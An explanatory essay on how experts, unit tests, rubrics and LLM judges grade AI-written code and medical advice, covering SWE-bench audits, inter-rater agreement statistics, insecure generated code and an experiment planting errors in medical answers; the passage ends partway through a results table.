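# Expert human evaluation of code and medical advice written by language models

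## What is being judged, and how experts and automated checks judge it

In expert evaluation, people with professional knowledge of a subject judge the output of a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a request. The output may be advice to a patient or source code. Programmers judge the code, particularly maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a software project accepts. Clinicians, the health professionals who treat patients, judge the medical advice. Experts' time is scarce and expensive, so researchers and companies grade most output with automated checks, meaning any grading done without a person. Expert and automated grades of the same output often differ.

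### A code change and an answer to a patient

METR's *Research Update* (2025) contains a typical piece of generated code. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) to add a function to a JavaScript library. The function returns the part of a text between two positions, counted in grapheme clusters, the units that a reader sees as single characters. An emoji of a family of four is one cluster, but the computer stores it as several characters, and JavaScript's built-in slicing function can split them. The agent's code finds every boundary between clusters and cuts at the two it needs, while the human author's code goes through the text and collects clusters one by one.

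The change is functional if it returns the right text when run. Given a tulip, a pizza slice and a pointing hand, and a request for the second cluster, it should return the pizza slice. Maintainers usually also expect a correct change to work for inputs that nobody tried, and to be written in a way that suits the project. The agent's code includes a line for the case of zero clusters, which can never take effect because the code has just set the count to the number of boundaries plus one. The line is harmless and no test would reveal it, but a careful maintainer would probably ask the author to remove it. The agent also added three checks on input types that the human version omits, and whether those are welcome depends on the project's habits. A change is safe if it breaks nothing elsewhere and gives attackers no way in. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*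 (2026) lists suspected malicious code among maintainers' reasons for rejecting AI-generated changes, along with incorrect fixes and code that would not build.

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) quotes a medical question as typical of the 142 studies it reviewed: "why am I experiencing sudden blurring of vision?" In an invented example, a model replies that blurring often comes from dry eyes, tiredness or old glasses, and that the patient should rest, try lubricating drops and see an optician in a few weeks if nothing improves. The statement about causes is true, but sudden blurring can also be a sign of a detaching retina or a stroke, which are both emergencies. The answer leaves out a necessary warning, an error of omission, and recommends an inappropriate delay, an error of commission.

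In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians grade short answers to examination-style questions. They defined a correct answer as medically accurate, sufficiently complete and free of false statements, and they counted an answer as incorrect if it omitted necessary information or was too vague to judge. By that definition, the advice about blurred vision is incorrect. The nearest medical counterpart of "functional" is what Tam and colleagues call usefulness, meaning that the person asking can act on the answer. The invented reply is easy to act on, which makes it more dangerous. Safety concerns how likely the answer is to lead to harm and how serious that harm would be.

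### How automated checks reach a verdict

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks that it gives the expected result. The human author wrote 26 unit tests for the slicing function, covering ten categories of input, including empty text, positions counted from the end and emoji with skin tones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a well-known benchmark of 500 tasks from real projects uses such tests for grading. Each task has one set of tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and another set that pass on the old code and should still pass after the change, to check that other features still work. The model is not given the tests, and its change succeeds only if all of them pass.

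A program can easily check multiple-choice answers against an answer key, a list of accepted answers, by comparing letters. Open answers are harder to check because a correct one can take many forms. The collection used by Philipp and colleagues included 3,040 questions on which none of five models had reproduced the reference answer word for word, so requiring an exact match would have marked every answer to them wrong. Physicians judged 59.2% of the answers from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to be correct. Multiple choice avoids this difficulty, but the model then only has to recognise the answer. Philipp and colleagues cite a study in which the performance of medical models fell by about 39% when the answer options were removed.

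A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or an automated grader uses to score an output. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, uses rubrics. An invented rubric for the question about blurred vision might give ten points for telling the patient to seek care the same day, four for asking about pain, flashes or weakness, and three for naming common causes, and subtract eight for advising the patient to wait. The reply above would score minus five out of seventeen. Under such a rubric, points earned on one criterion can offset points missed or lost on another. METR graded code more strictly. Reviewers looked for five kinds of failure, and a change counted as complete only if it had none.

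Whether the output meets each criterion is increasingly decided by an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of a language model. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and either a reference answer or a rubric, and it returns a verdict in a fixed format. Unlike simple matching, it can handle paraphrase. But its verdict is also generated text and has its own faults. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models graded their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did, by roughly 8 to 16 percentage points.

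### What an expert does instead

An expert reads the output and asks what would happen if somebody used it. Maintainers review generated code as a pull request, a change proposed for inclusion in the project. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) cites earlier research in which maintainers judged a change by its quality, its fit with the project's style and architecture, and its test coverage. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions. Their main reason for asking was that the change did not solve the problem, broke other code or was of poor quality. Clinicians ask similar questions. In the studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, evaluators judged whether an answer reflected current best practice, whether its reasoning was sound and whether it contained potentially harmful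 information. A clinician also fills in details the patient did not mention, such as age or whether one or both eyes are affected.

Experts can also decline to judge. The physicians who worked with Philipp and colleagues could abstain when they lacked the expertise to grade an answer confidently. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine LLM judges in the study abstained on about half a percent of answers or fewer, and two of the strongest never did. If a judge never abstains, its grades don't show which answers it lacked the expertise to grade.

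Experts sometimes reject work for reasons other than its quality. Some of the maintainers in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* rejected AI-generated code on principle, or because it looked machine-made, and most closed the request without comment. Counts of accepted and rejected changes from ordinary project work therefore reflect more than quality, and an evaluation has to ask its reviewers for their reasons.

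### Code can be run

The two fields differ mainly in that people can run code before they rely on it, but usually cannot observe the consequences of medical advice until a patient has acted on it. Anyone who doubts the slicing function can call it with a new emoji, see the result at once, repeat the test many times, and discard the copy if it fails. As METR notes, tests are also reusable and quick, and need no human review. If the patient with blurred vision waits three weeks, there is only one outcome to observe, and it comes too late to help that patient. It would also be weak evidence about the advice, since people whose eyes were merely tired would recover anyway.

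Automated checks of medical advice mostly compare the model's answer with an answer key or rubric written beforehand. A clinician who grades an answer for harm is predicting what would happen if a patient followed it, and the clinician who wrote the rubric made the same kind of prediction. If the two disagree, there is no trial run to show which of them is wrong.

The advantage of code has limits. Tests cover only the inputs that their author thought of. METR points out that documentation quality is hard to test automatically, and a program that runs perfectly today may be hard to change next year. A maintainer who judges these qualities is also predicting how well the code will serve the people who work on it later.

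### False passes and false fails

An automated check can accept a bad output, called a false pass, or reject a good one, called a false fail.

OpenAI gives a clear example of a false fail. One task asked for a diagram tool to take account of type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The reference patch, the human-written change that originally solved the task, added a helper function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions it, so a working solution that gives its helper another name fails with an import error before the tests check anything. In another task, the original change fixed three separate problems and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed only that problem and failed.

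False passes happen when tests check too little. In an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports tests that only partly check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. A rubric can also check too little. Without the criterion about same-day care and the penalty for advising delay, the invented reply about blurred vision would lose no points for its most serious faults.

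Whether a pass is false depends on whether it is supposed to show that the code works or that it is ready to merge. METR reviewed 15 of its agent's code changes by hand, four of which had passed the human author's tests. One of the four had a fault in its core function, so its pass was false by either standard. The other three did what the task asked, so their passes were false only by the second standard. METR judged none of the 15 changes fit to merge without further work, and all four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own.

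### Measuring how far experts agree

Calling a pass false requires knowing that the output is bad, and experts do not always agree on that. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without saying where the changes came from, and the maintainers accepted only about 68%. Evaluators therefore report inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent reviewers give the same output the same grade. This measures consistency, so reviewers can agree and still be wrong, for example when they share a misconception.

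Percent agreement is the simplest measure, the share of outputs to which two reviewers gave the same grade. Its weakness is that two people will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each grade. Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

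Suppose two physicians each grade the same 100 answers as right or wrong.

| | Physician B: wrong | Physician B: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A: wrong | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Physician A: right | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 6 = 86 answers, so p_o is 0.86. Each says "wrong" 87% of the time and "right" 13% of the time. If they graded at those rates without reading the answers, both would say "wrong" on 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of them and "right" on 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7%. Chance agreement p_e is the sum, about 0.774. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38.

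Percent agreement and kappa differ so much because most of the answers fall in one class. Two physicians who call nearly every answer wrong will agree most of the time, and chance alone accounts for 77 of the 86 agreements. The physicians achieved about nine of the 23 points of agreement possible beyond chance. Of the 20 answers that at least one physician called right, both called only six right. If the same 14 disagreements had come with 43 answers that both called wrong and 43 that both called right, percent agreement would still be 86%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72.

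The same happens with real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the grades two examiners gave to the left eyes of 60 dogs. The examiners agreed on 88% of the eyes, grading nearly all of those as fit for breeding, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the classes and kept the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77. Among the medical answers that Philipp and colleagues studied, percent agreement and kappa differed most for the two weakest models, which answered only about 14% and 17% of questions correctly.

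Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some treat it as a defect of the statistic. Which figure matters depends on how the ratings are used. Both physicians in the example put the model's accuracy at 13%, so their disagreements cancel out in an overall score, but one physician's ratings are a poor predictor of which answers the other will mark as right. The same effect occurs when harmful answers are rare, and it matters more there. If two clinicians each flag three answers in a hundred as harmful and never flag the same one, they agree on 94% of the answers and kappa is slightly below zero.

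Kowalska and colleagues advise reporting agreement for each class alongside kappa. In the example, agreement is 92% for "wrong" and 46% for "right". They also warn that the cut-offs for kappa's usual verbal labels, which class 0.38 as "fair", are somewhat arbitrary. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that kappa depends so heavily on the mix of cases that nobody can reliably compare values from different studies.

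Cohen's kappa handles only two reviewers, but Krippendorff's alpha works with any number, even if some skipped items. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can count large disagreements as worse than small ones. When the ten physicians rated questions as easy, medium or hard, Philipp and colleagues squared the distance between grades, so a disagreement between easy and hard counted four times as much as one between easy and medium. Alpha was only 0.21 for difficulty, compared with 0.60 for the correctness of answers.

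The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores, such as a quality rating from 1 to 10. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs, rather than from the reviewers or noise. Like kappa, it can be low even when reviewers hardly differ, if the outputs are all about equally good. It has several versions, which can give different values for the same scores. If one clinician scores three answers 4, 6 and 8, and a stricter colleague scores them 2, 4 and 6, the ICC for consistency is 1 because the gap between their scores is always two points. The ICC for absolute agreement, which takes that gap into account, is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat such a difference between the two values as a sign of systematic bias between raters. Readers can't interpret an ICC unless the evaluation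 names the version it used. Geijer and colleagues pass on the advice to use at least three raters and 30 varied observations.

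## When unit tests can settle whether code is correct

For some tasks, unit tests alone can show that a code change is correct, so nobody has to recruit reviewers or measure how much they agree. Much of the evidence about which tasks these are comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose tests programmers have since checked several times.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

The creators of SWE-bench collected issues, which are bug reports and feature requests, from 12 open-source Python projects. Each project had already resolved the issue by merging a pull request that contained both a reference patch and new or altered tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) and Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the grading, which goes in this order:

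1. The evaluator restores the project to its state before the fix and gives the agent only that code and the text of the issue.
2. The agent edits the project's files, and the evaluator applies those edits to the old code as a patch.
3. The evaluator adds the test files from the original pull request.
4. A script runs both sets of tests, the ones for the fix (called FAIL_TO_PASS) and the ones for features that already worked (PASS_TO_PASS), and counts the task as solved only if all of them pass.

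A task from sympy, an algebra library, shows the method at its best. A user reported that `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The FAIL_TO_PASS test runs `kernS` on that text and checks that the result is 2x/(x − 1). The old code crashes, so the test fails. Any fix that makes `kernS` return the right formula passes, whichever lines it changes.

Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench Verified, the later version with 500 tasks, checks for breakage using only the tests in the files that the original pull request touched. They cite a finding that some generated patches break tests elsewhere in the project. Anyone grading changes to their own software can catch such breakage by running the whole test suite.

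### What has to be true for a pass to be enough

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, written for developers checking the tasks, sets out two assumptions behind grading code with unit tests. The issue must be specific enough for a programmer to work out what a correct solution would do, and the tests must check for that and nothing else. This kind of grading also assumes that whoever wants the code has no requirements beyond the behaviour the tests check. If all three assumptions hold, an expert who reads a passing change will have little to add.

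Unit tests can come close to settling whether a function that sorts a list is correct. The function's specification fits in one sentence. A test needs only the input and output to check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A script can run this check on a million lists, including an empty list and lists with duplicates, and can also time the function if speed matters.

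The `kernS` test is weaker, although the developer who reviewed it gave it the best possible grade. It tries only one input, so a patch that recognised that exact text and returned the expected formula would pass without fixing the fault. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), how much a pass shows depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected results are right, and whether the tests ran properly. Researchers who re-ran patches from early program-repair systems found problems with how the tests ran. Some test scripts checked only weak stand-ins for the output. In one set-up for the language PHP, the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

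### Developers check the tests

In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 developers experienced in Python to check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers labelling each task separately. Every developer first had to pass an onboarding test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled themselves. The two main questions were whether the issue was specific enough for a meaningful attempt and whether every reasonable solution would pass the tests, and developers answered each on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On the second question, 0 meant that the tests covered all possible solutions, 1 that an unusual solution might fail, 2 that some reasonable solutions might fail, and 3 that the tests were too narrow or too broad, or checked something other than what the issue was about.

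OpenAI gave the developers a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, as an example of a 3. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether he was missing something. A programmer could reasonably make the setting work or remove it, but scikit-learn's developers decided to phase it out. The test requires a warning with the exact wording they settled on in the pull request discussion. An agent that sees only the user's question has almost no chance of producing that wording.

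OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels and discarded any task with a 2 or 3 on either question, or with another major flaw. Developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, the filter removed 68.3% of the tasks. Using the most severe label makes the filter strict. If each developer wrongly flagged a sound task one time in ten, independently of the others, the rule would discard 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the sound tasks. OpenAI accepted that it was probably discarding good tasks in exchange for more confidence in the ones it kept.

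OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of those in the original benchmark. Scores rose partly because the new set has easier tasks, but they also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the discarded tests had been rejecting correct code.

The developers were looking for tests that would fail a correct solution. The form had no direct question about whether a wrong solution could pass, though they could mention this under "other issues". A task could therefore get through their review with a test as weak as the one for `kernS`.

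### Two audits in 2026

For a while the filtering seemed to have worked. In June 2025 Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

OpenAI published a much worse result in February 2026. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. That percentage can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because one would expect flaws to be more common in hard tasks. But the 82 tasks alone are 16% of the benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate. Having more reviewers per task may explain some of the difference.

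In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. In the task about the diagram tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code, a user wanted the diagram to show "a : String" for a parameter named `a`, but the tests required a helper function named `get_annotation`. If that name is missing, Python can't load the test file, so every test in it fails. An agent could produce the diagram the user wanted and still score zero, and any older tests in the file would appear broken too. An engineer could fix the task by giving the function's name in the description or, better, by testing the diagram.

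Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out, as in the task that described only one of three problems. In that task, sympy's function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a exactly, as with a = 17 × 17, n = 5, p = 17, where 0⁵ and 289 both leave remainder 0. The obvious repair is to check for this case and include 0. This fixes the reported problem but fails the tests, because the original pull request also extended the function to divisors that are not prime, and the tests cover that extension. The remaining 5.1% had flaws of other kinds.

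A model that passes tests like these may have seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Good code from a programmer who did not know this would unfairly fail the same test.

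OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later after an audit, which Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates to July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before they saw any automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In parallel, AI agents investigated the same tasks by running tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

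The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent pipeline found it in 4.1%. When a test lets bad code through, there is no failed attempt to investigate, which may be why the agents missed so many of these tasks. For the same reason, there are probably more of them among the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag and nobody reviewed.

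The scores support the engineers. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but only 482 tasks remain without the 249 broken ones. So at least 105 passes came on tasks that the engineers considered broken. About 69 of the broken tasks had thin tests. Even if the model passed all of those, that leaves about 36 passes where it presumably guessed or remembered something it could not have learned from the description. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the scores without the broken ones. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, similarly found that about a third of the pass and fail verdicts it reviewed on SWE-Bench Pro were wrong.

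### Adding tests helps, up to a point

The natural response to thin tests is to write more of them. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model do this for SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote tests for lines of code that the existing tests never reached. It also wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. Yu and colleagues ran the enlarged test suites on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the enlarged suites. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

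One of Yu and colleagues' examples comes from Django. The task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. These patches fail when the password is a number, so Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. I expect most Django maintainers would agree, but the request as they quote it does not mention numeric passwords, and an engineer applying OpenAI's standard might call a test that includes them too broad.

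Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the new tests required something specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests. Even with those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15%. False passes are therefore a large problem, but a language model given the reference patch tends to write tests that require incidental details of that patch.

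Another approach is to search for inputs on which the agent's code and the reference patch behave differently. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, a tool that does this, and applied it to patches from three agents. A difference does not show that the agent is wrong, because two programs may handle an unspecified case differently and both be acceptable. In one study that Wu, Feng and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their text from the developers' own. Automated comparison can show an expert which input to examine, but the expert still has to decide what the software was supposed to do. The PatchDiff researchers used an "uncertain" label for cases where they could not tell.

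### Code that works and can be exploited

All of this concerns what the code does for an ordinary user. An attacker will send input that no ordinary user would, and functional tests seldom cover such input.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how often code passes functional tests but is insecure. They built 186 tasks from features that human programmers had once written with a security flaw and later fixed. Each task has functional tests and separate security tests, and its description does not mention security. In one task, an agent had to rewrite Django's function for checking a password. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check so that the response takes the usual time. The agent's version returned immediately. Both versions give the same result, so a test that checks only the result can't distinguish them, but an attacker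 who times the responses can find out which usernames exist.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, repeated the exercise with newer models, seven programming languages and 450 tasks. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, depending on the model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the known attack on 25.1% of the tasks. They also reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for secure code.

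| Source | Agent or model | Code works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Wu, Ge and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Wu, Ge and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol, asked for secure code | 87.6% | 46.2% |

The reminder nearly doubled the share of secure solutions with little loss of function, but almost half of the working code was still open to attack. These rates apply to places where people had already made a security mistake, so they don't measure the share of everyday generated code that is exploitable, which is presumably much lower.

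Code can pass every functional test and still be insecure. Kimi-K3 was asked to write a service that imports uploaded archives containing files in YAML, a text format for data. It wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault they exposed. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the default YAML reader, which lets an attacker upload a file that creates any kind of Java object. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted reader and passed all the tests.

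The share of attempts that produced working and secure code varied widely with the type of flaw. Across the six models, it was 34.3% where the risk was a memory error, which a programmer can prevent with a local check, such as making sure that data fits the space reserved for it. It was 0.7% where the code could reveal information it should have withheld. To prevent such leaks, someone who knows the system has to specify which data are confidential, because a programmer can't work this out from the code alone.

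Coding agents can also write less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects, made similar code elsewhere in the project either secure or insecure, and had agents fill the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's code built successfully and withstood an attack in 91% of runs with secure examples and 42% with insecure ones. All five models tested did worse with insecure examples, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A good security result on a clean project is therefore weak evidence that an agent will write secure code in an old project with flaws.

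A successful attack in a security test proves that such a flaw exists, but a failed one rules out only that attack, so security tests prove less than functional tests do. Experts also have to write or check these tests. The five security specialists who worked with Wu, Ge and colleagues found that many of the existing tests read the source code instead of attacking the running program, so a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comment. The specialists rewrote all the tests with an AI agent's help. Asking the agent that wrote the code to review it is an easier first step. In the study by Sun and colleagues, agents recognised the flaw in only 69.9% of the vulnerable code they had written. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm.

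### When to send code to an expert

It makes sense to have an expert look at the tests before anyone looks at the outputs, because one corrected test improves the grade of every model that attempts the task. After that, the evaluator can go through these questions for each task:

1. Could two competent programmers read the description and disagree about what the code should do? If so, rewrite the description, or have an expert grade the outputs.
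2. Do the tests depend on a name, a message or a behaviour that the description leaves out? Having someone write a second correct solution without seeing the tests is a good way to find out. If it fails, repair the tests, and until then have an expert read the failures.
3. Can a plausible wrong solution pass? Write one and try it. If it passes, add tests, and have an expert read a sample of the passes.
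4. Does the code handle passwords, permissions, private data or input from strangers? Send it to someone with security experience even if it passes everything.
5. Will other people have to maintain the code? Then a maintainer should read it, since METR's maintainers asked for revisions to many changes that had passed their tests.

If the answer to all five is no, the test result can stand without an expert.

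## When answer keys and rubrics can settle whether medical advice is correct

For some medical questions, an answer key settles whether an answer is correct almost as firmly as a unit test settles whether a list is sorted. Rubrics cover many more questions, but an answer can get full marks on a rubric and still contain a dangerous mistake.

### Exam questions and patients' questions

The question "What causes type 1 diabetes?" has one accepted answer: the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. Anyone who compares a reply with that answer should reach the same verdict. Questions about patients can work the same way if the examiner supplies the age, symptoms and test results and asks for the best of four options. The examiner has then decided which facts matter and which actions are worth considering.

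Models do much worse on exam questions without the answer options. In *From Small to Large* (2026), mean accuracy on 2,576 questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the study that Philipp and colleagues cite found the same pattern. Guessing explains part of the gap, since a model that could answer 50.9% of the questions without options and guessed the rest among four options would score about 63%. The other 19 points presumably come from recognising the right option or ruling out wrong ones, which a model can't do with a patient's question because it comes without options.

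Some exam questions make no sense without their options, such as those that ask which of several statements is false. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) turned exam items into open questions only where the text alone was enough to answer them, and grading the replies then required an LLM judge. Answer keys are also less useful than they used to be for assessing the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested the same eight models on eight medical benchmarks. On three benchmarks of medical knowledge, the top three models all scored at least 85 out of 100.

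A parent who asks what to give a child for ear infection pain doesn't provide a list of options to choose from. Acetaminophen and ibuprofen are both reasonable, so an answer key that named only one would reject good answers. Aspirin, another common painkiller, can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness, in children. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) showed clinical reviewers an answer to such a question in which aspirin had replaced the other two drugs. One reviewer had to infer from the phrasing that the patient was under 16. When a fact like that is missing, the best reply may be to ask for it. In *InclusionMed*, seven of the top ten models did worst on criteria about gathering and clarifying information.

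An answer can also do harm without containing a false statement. In an example from Farrow and colleagues, a patient taking sertraline, an antidepressant, is told that feeling worse in the first two weeks is common, and that they should taper the dose with a doctor rather than stop abruptly. This is standard advice, but a clinician would also expect a warning to seek help at once if suicidal thoughts appear. A program that compares the reply with a list of true statements would find no error. NOHARM, a safety study covered later with clinician reviews, also documented omissions.

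### How HealthBench turns clinical judgement into points

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. A rubric has 11.45 criteria on average, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Physicians wrote about 86% of the criteria, each for a single conversation. The rest come from a bank of 34 general criteria, each of which applies to a conversation only if at least two-thirds of the physicians consulted considered it relevant.

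An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, reads the answer once for each criterion and decides whether the answer meets it. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write the score as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

score = (sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

A negative criterion describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses points. The invented reply about blurred vision would get −5 of a possible 17 points, a score of −29%. Physicians sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, which a later section covers.

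HealthBench Professional (2026) applies the method to 525 queries from clinicians who wanted help with patient care, paperwork or medical evidence. GPT-5.4 grades the answers, and the score is adjusted for length because longer answers can influence automated grades. The rubrics are much shorter than HealthBench's, with 2.16 criteria on average, but the benchmark still distinguishes between current models, which HealthBench barely does. The eight models in *InclusionMed* had HealthBench scores with a standard deviation of no more than four points, and the researchers dropped HealthBench.

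In the ear infection example, a rubric can handle everything that an answer key cannot. One criterion can accept either acetaminophen or ibuprofen, another can reward asking the child's age, and a third can subtract points for recommending aspirin. If a rubric awards points for a warning, an answer that omits it scores lower. But a rubric covers only the points that the physician thought of before seeing the answer.

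### An experiment with planted errors

Farrow and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how an error that the rubric's author may not have foreseen affects an answer's score. In their illustration, the same rubric and judge gave indistinguishable scores to two answers to the same question, though one gave a safe instruction and the other contained a hundredfold dose error.

Suppose an answer recommends 500 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen), and an altered copy recommends 50,000 mg, which could be fatal. Suppose also that the rubric gives five points for suggesting a suitable painkiller, four for asking about other medicines and six for explaining when to see a doctor. Both answers score 15 out of 15 because they meet all three criteria, none of which requires the judge to check the dose.

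In the experiment, OpenAI's o3 model answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Two other models decided which of 13 types of error could plausibly go into each answer. Another model then planted one error and changed the rest of the text only where needed to avoid contradictions. A program checked the size of the edit, and an LLM judge checked that the error was present, fluent and medically important. Each benchmark's usual judge then graded both versions separately with the original rubric. This produced 1,921 matched pairs for HealthBench, 1,723 for HealthBench Professional and 2,700 for LiveMedBench.

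Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two senior physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist) judged whether the errors in 117 of the HealthBench pairs could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers independently assessed each pair, and they answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. They agreed on 81 pairs (69.2%) and disagreed mostly about errors that add to an answer or strengthen it without contradicting it. In one, an invented study supported a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it could persuade the patient to consent. Because the reviewers saw the altered words highlighted, their answers measure how serious the errors are but provide little evidence of how easily a clinician would spot them.

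The table gives the reviewers' verdicts and the HealthBench results for each type of error. The last column is the share of questions where the rubric had no specific criterion about the altered content, as judged by a majority of three language models.

| Error | What the altered answer does | Reviews saying it could change care | Original scored higher | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
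| Under-triage | Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 100% | 72.8% | 24% |
| Treatment error | Recommends treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94.4% | 60.5% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends a treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 94.4% | 56.7% | 47% |
| Over-triage | Urges immediate care for a minor problem | 72.2% | 46.6% | 47% |
| Omission | Leaves out a critical step or warning | 94.4% | 33.6% | 35% |
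| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong illness | 77.8% | 31.3% | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | Applies a finding about one group to everyone | 66.7% | 20.3% | 64% |
| Dosage error | Gives the right drug in the wrong amount or at the wrong times | 100% | 19.9% | 72% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds an illness without support | 72.2% | 19.0% | 80% |
| Evidence fabrication | Cites an invented study, statistic or guideline | 50.0% | 18.8% | 95% |
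| Overconfidence | Presents an uncertain conclusion as certain | 66.7% | 17.8% | 79% |
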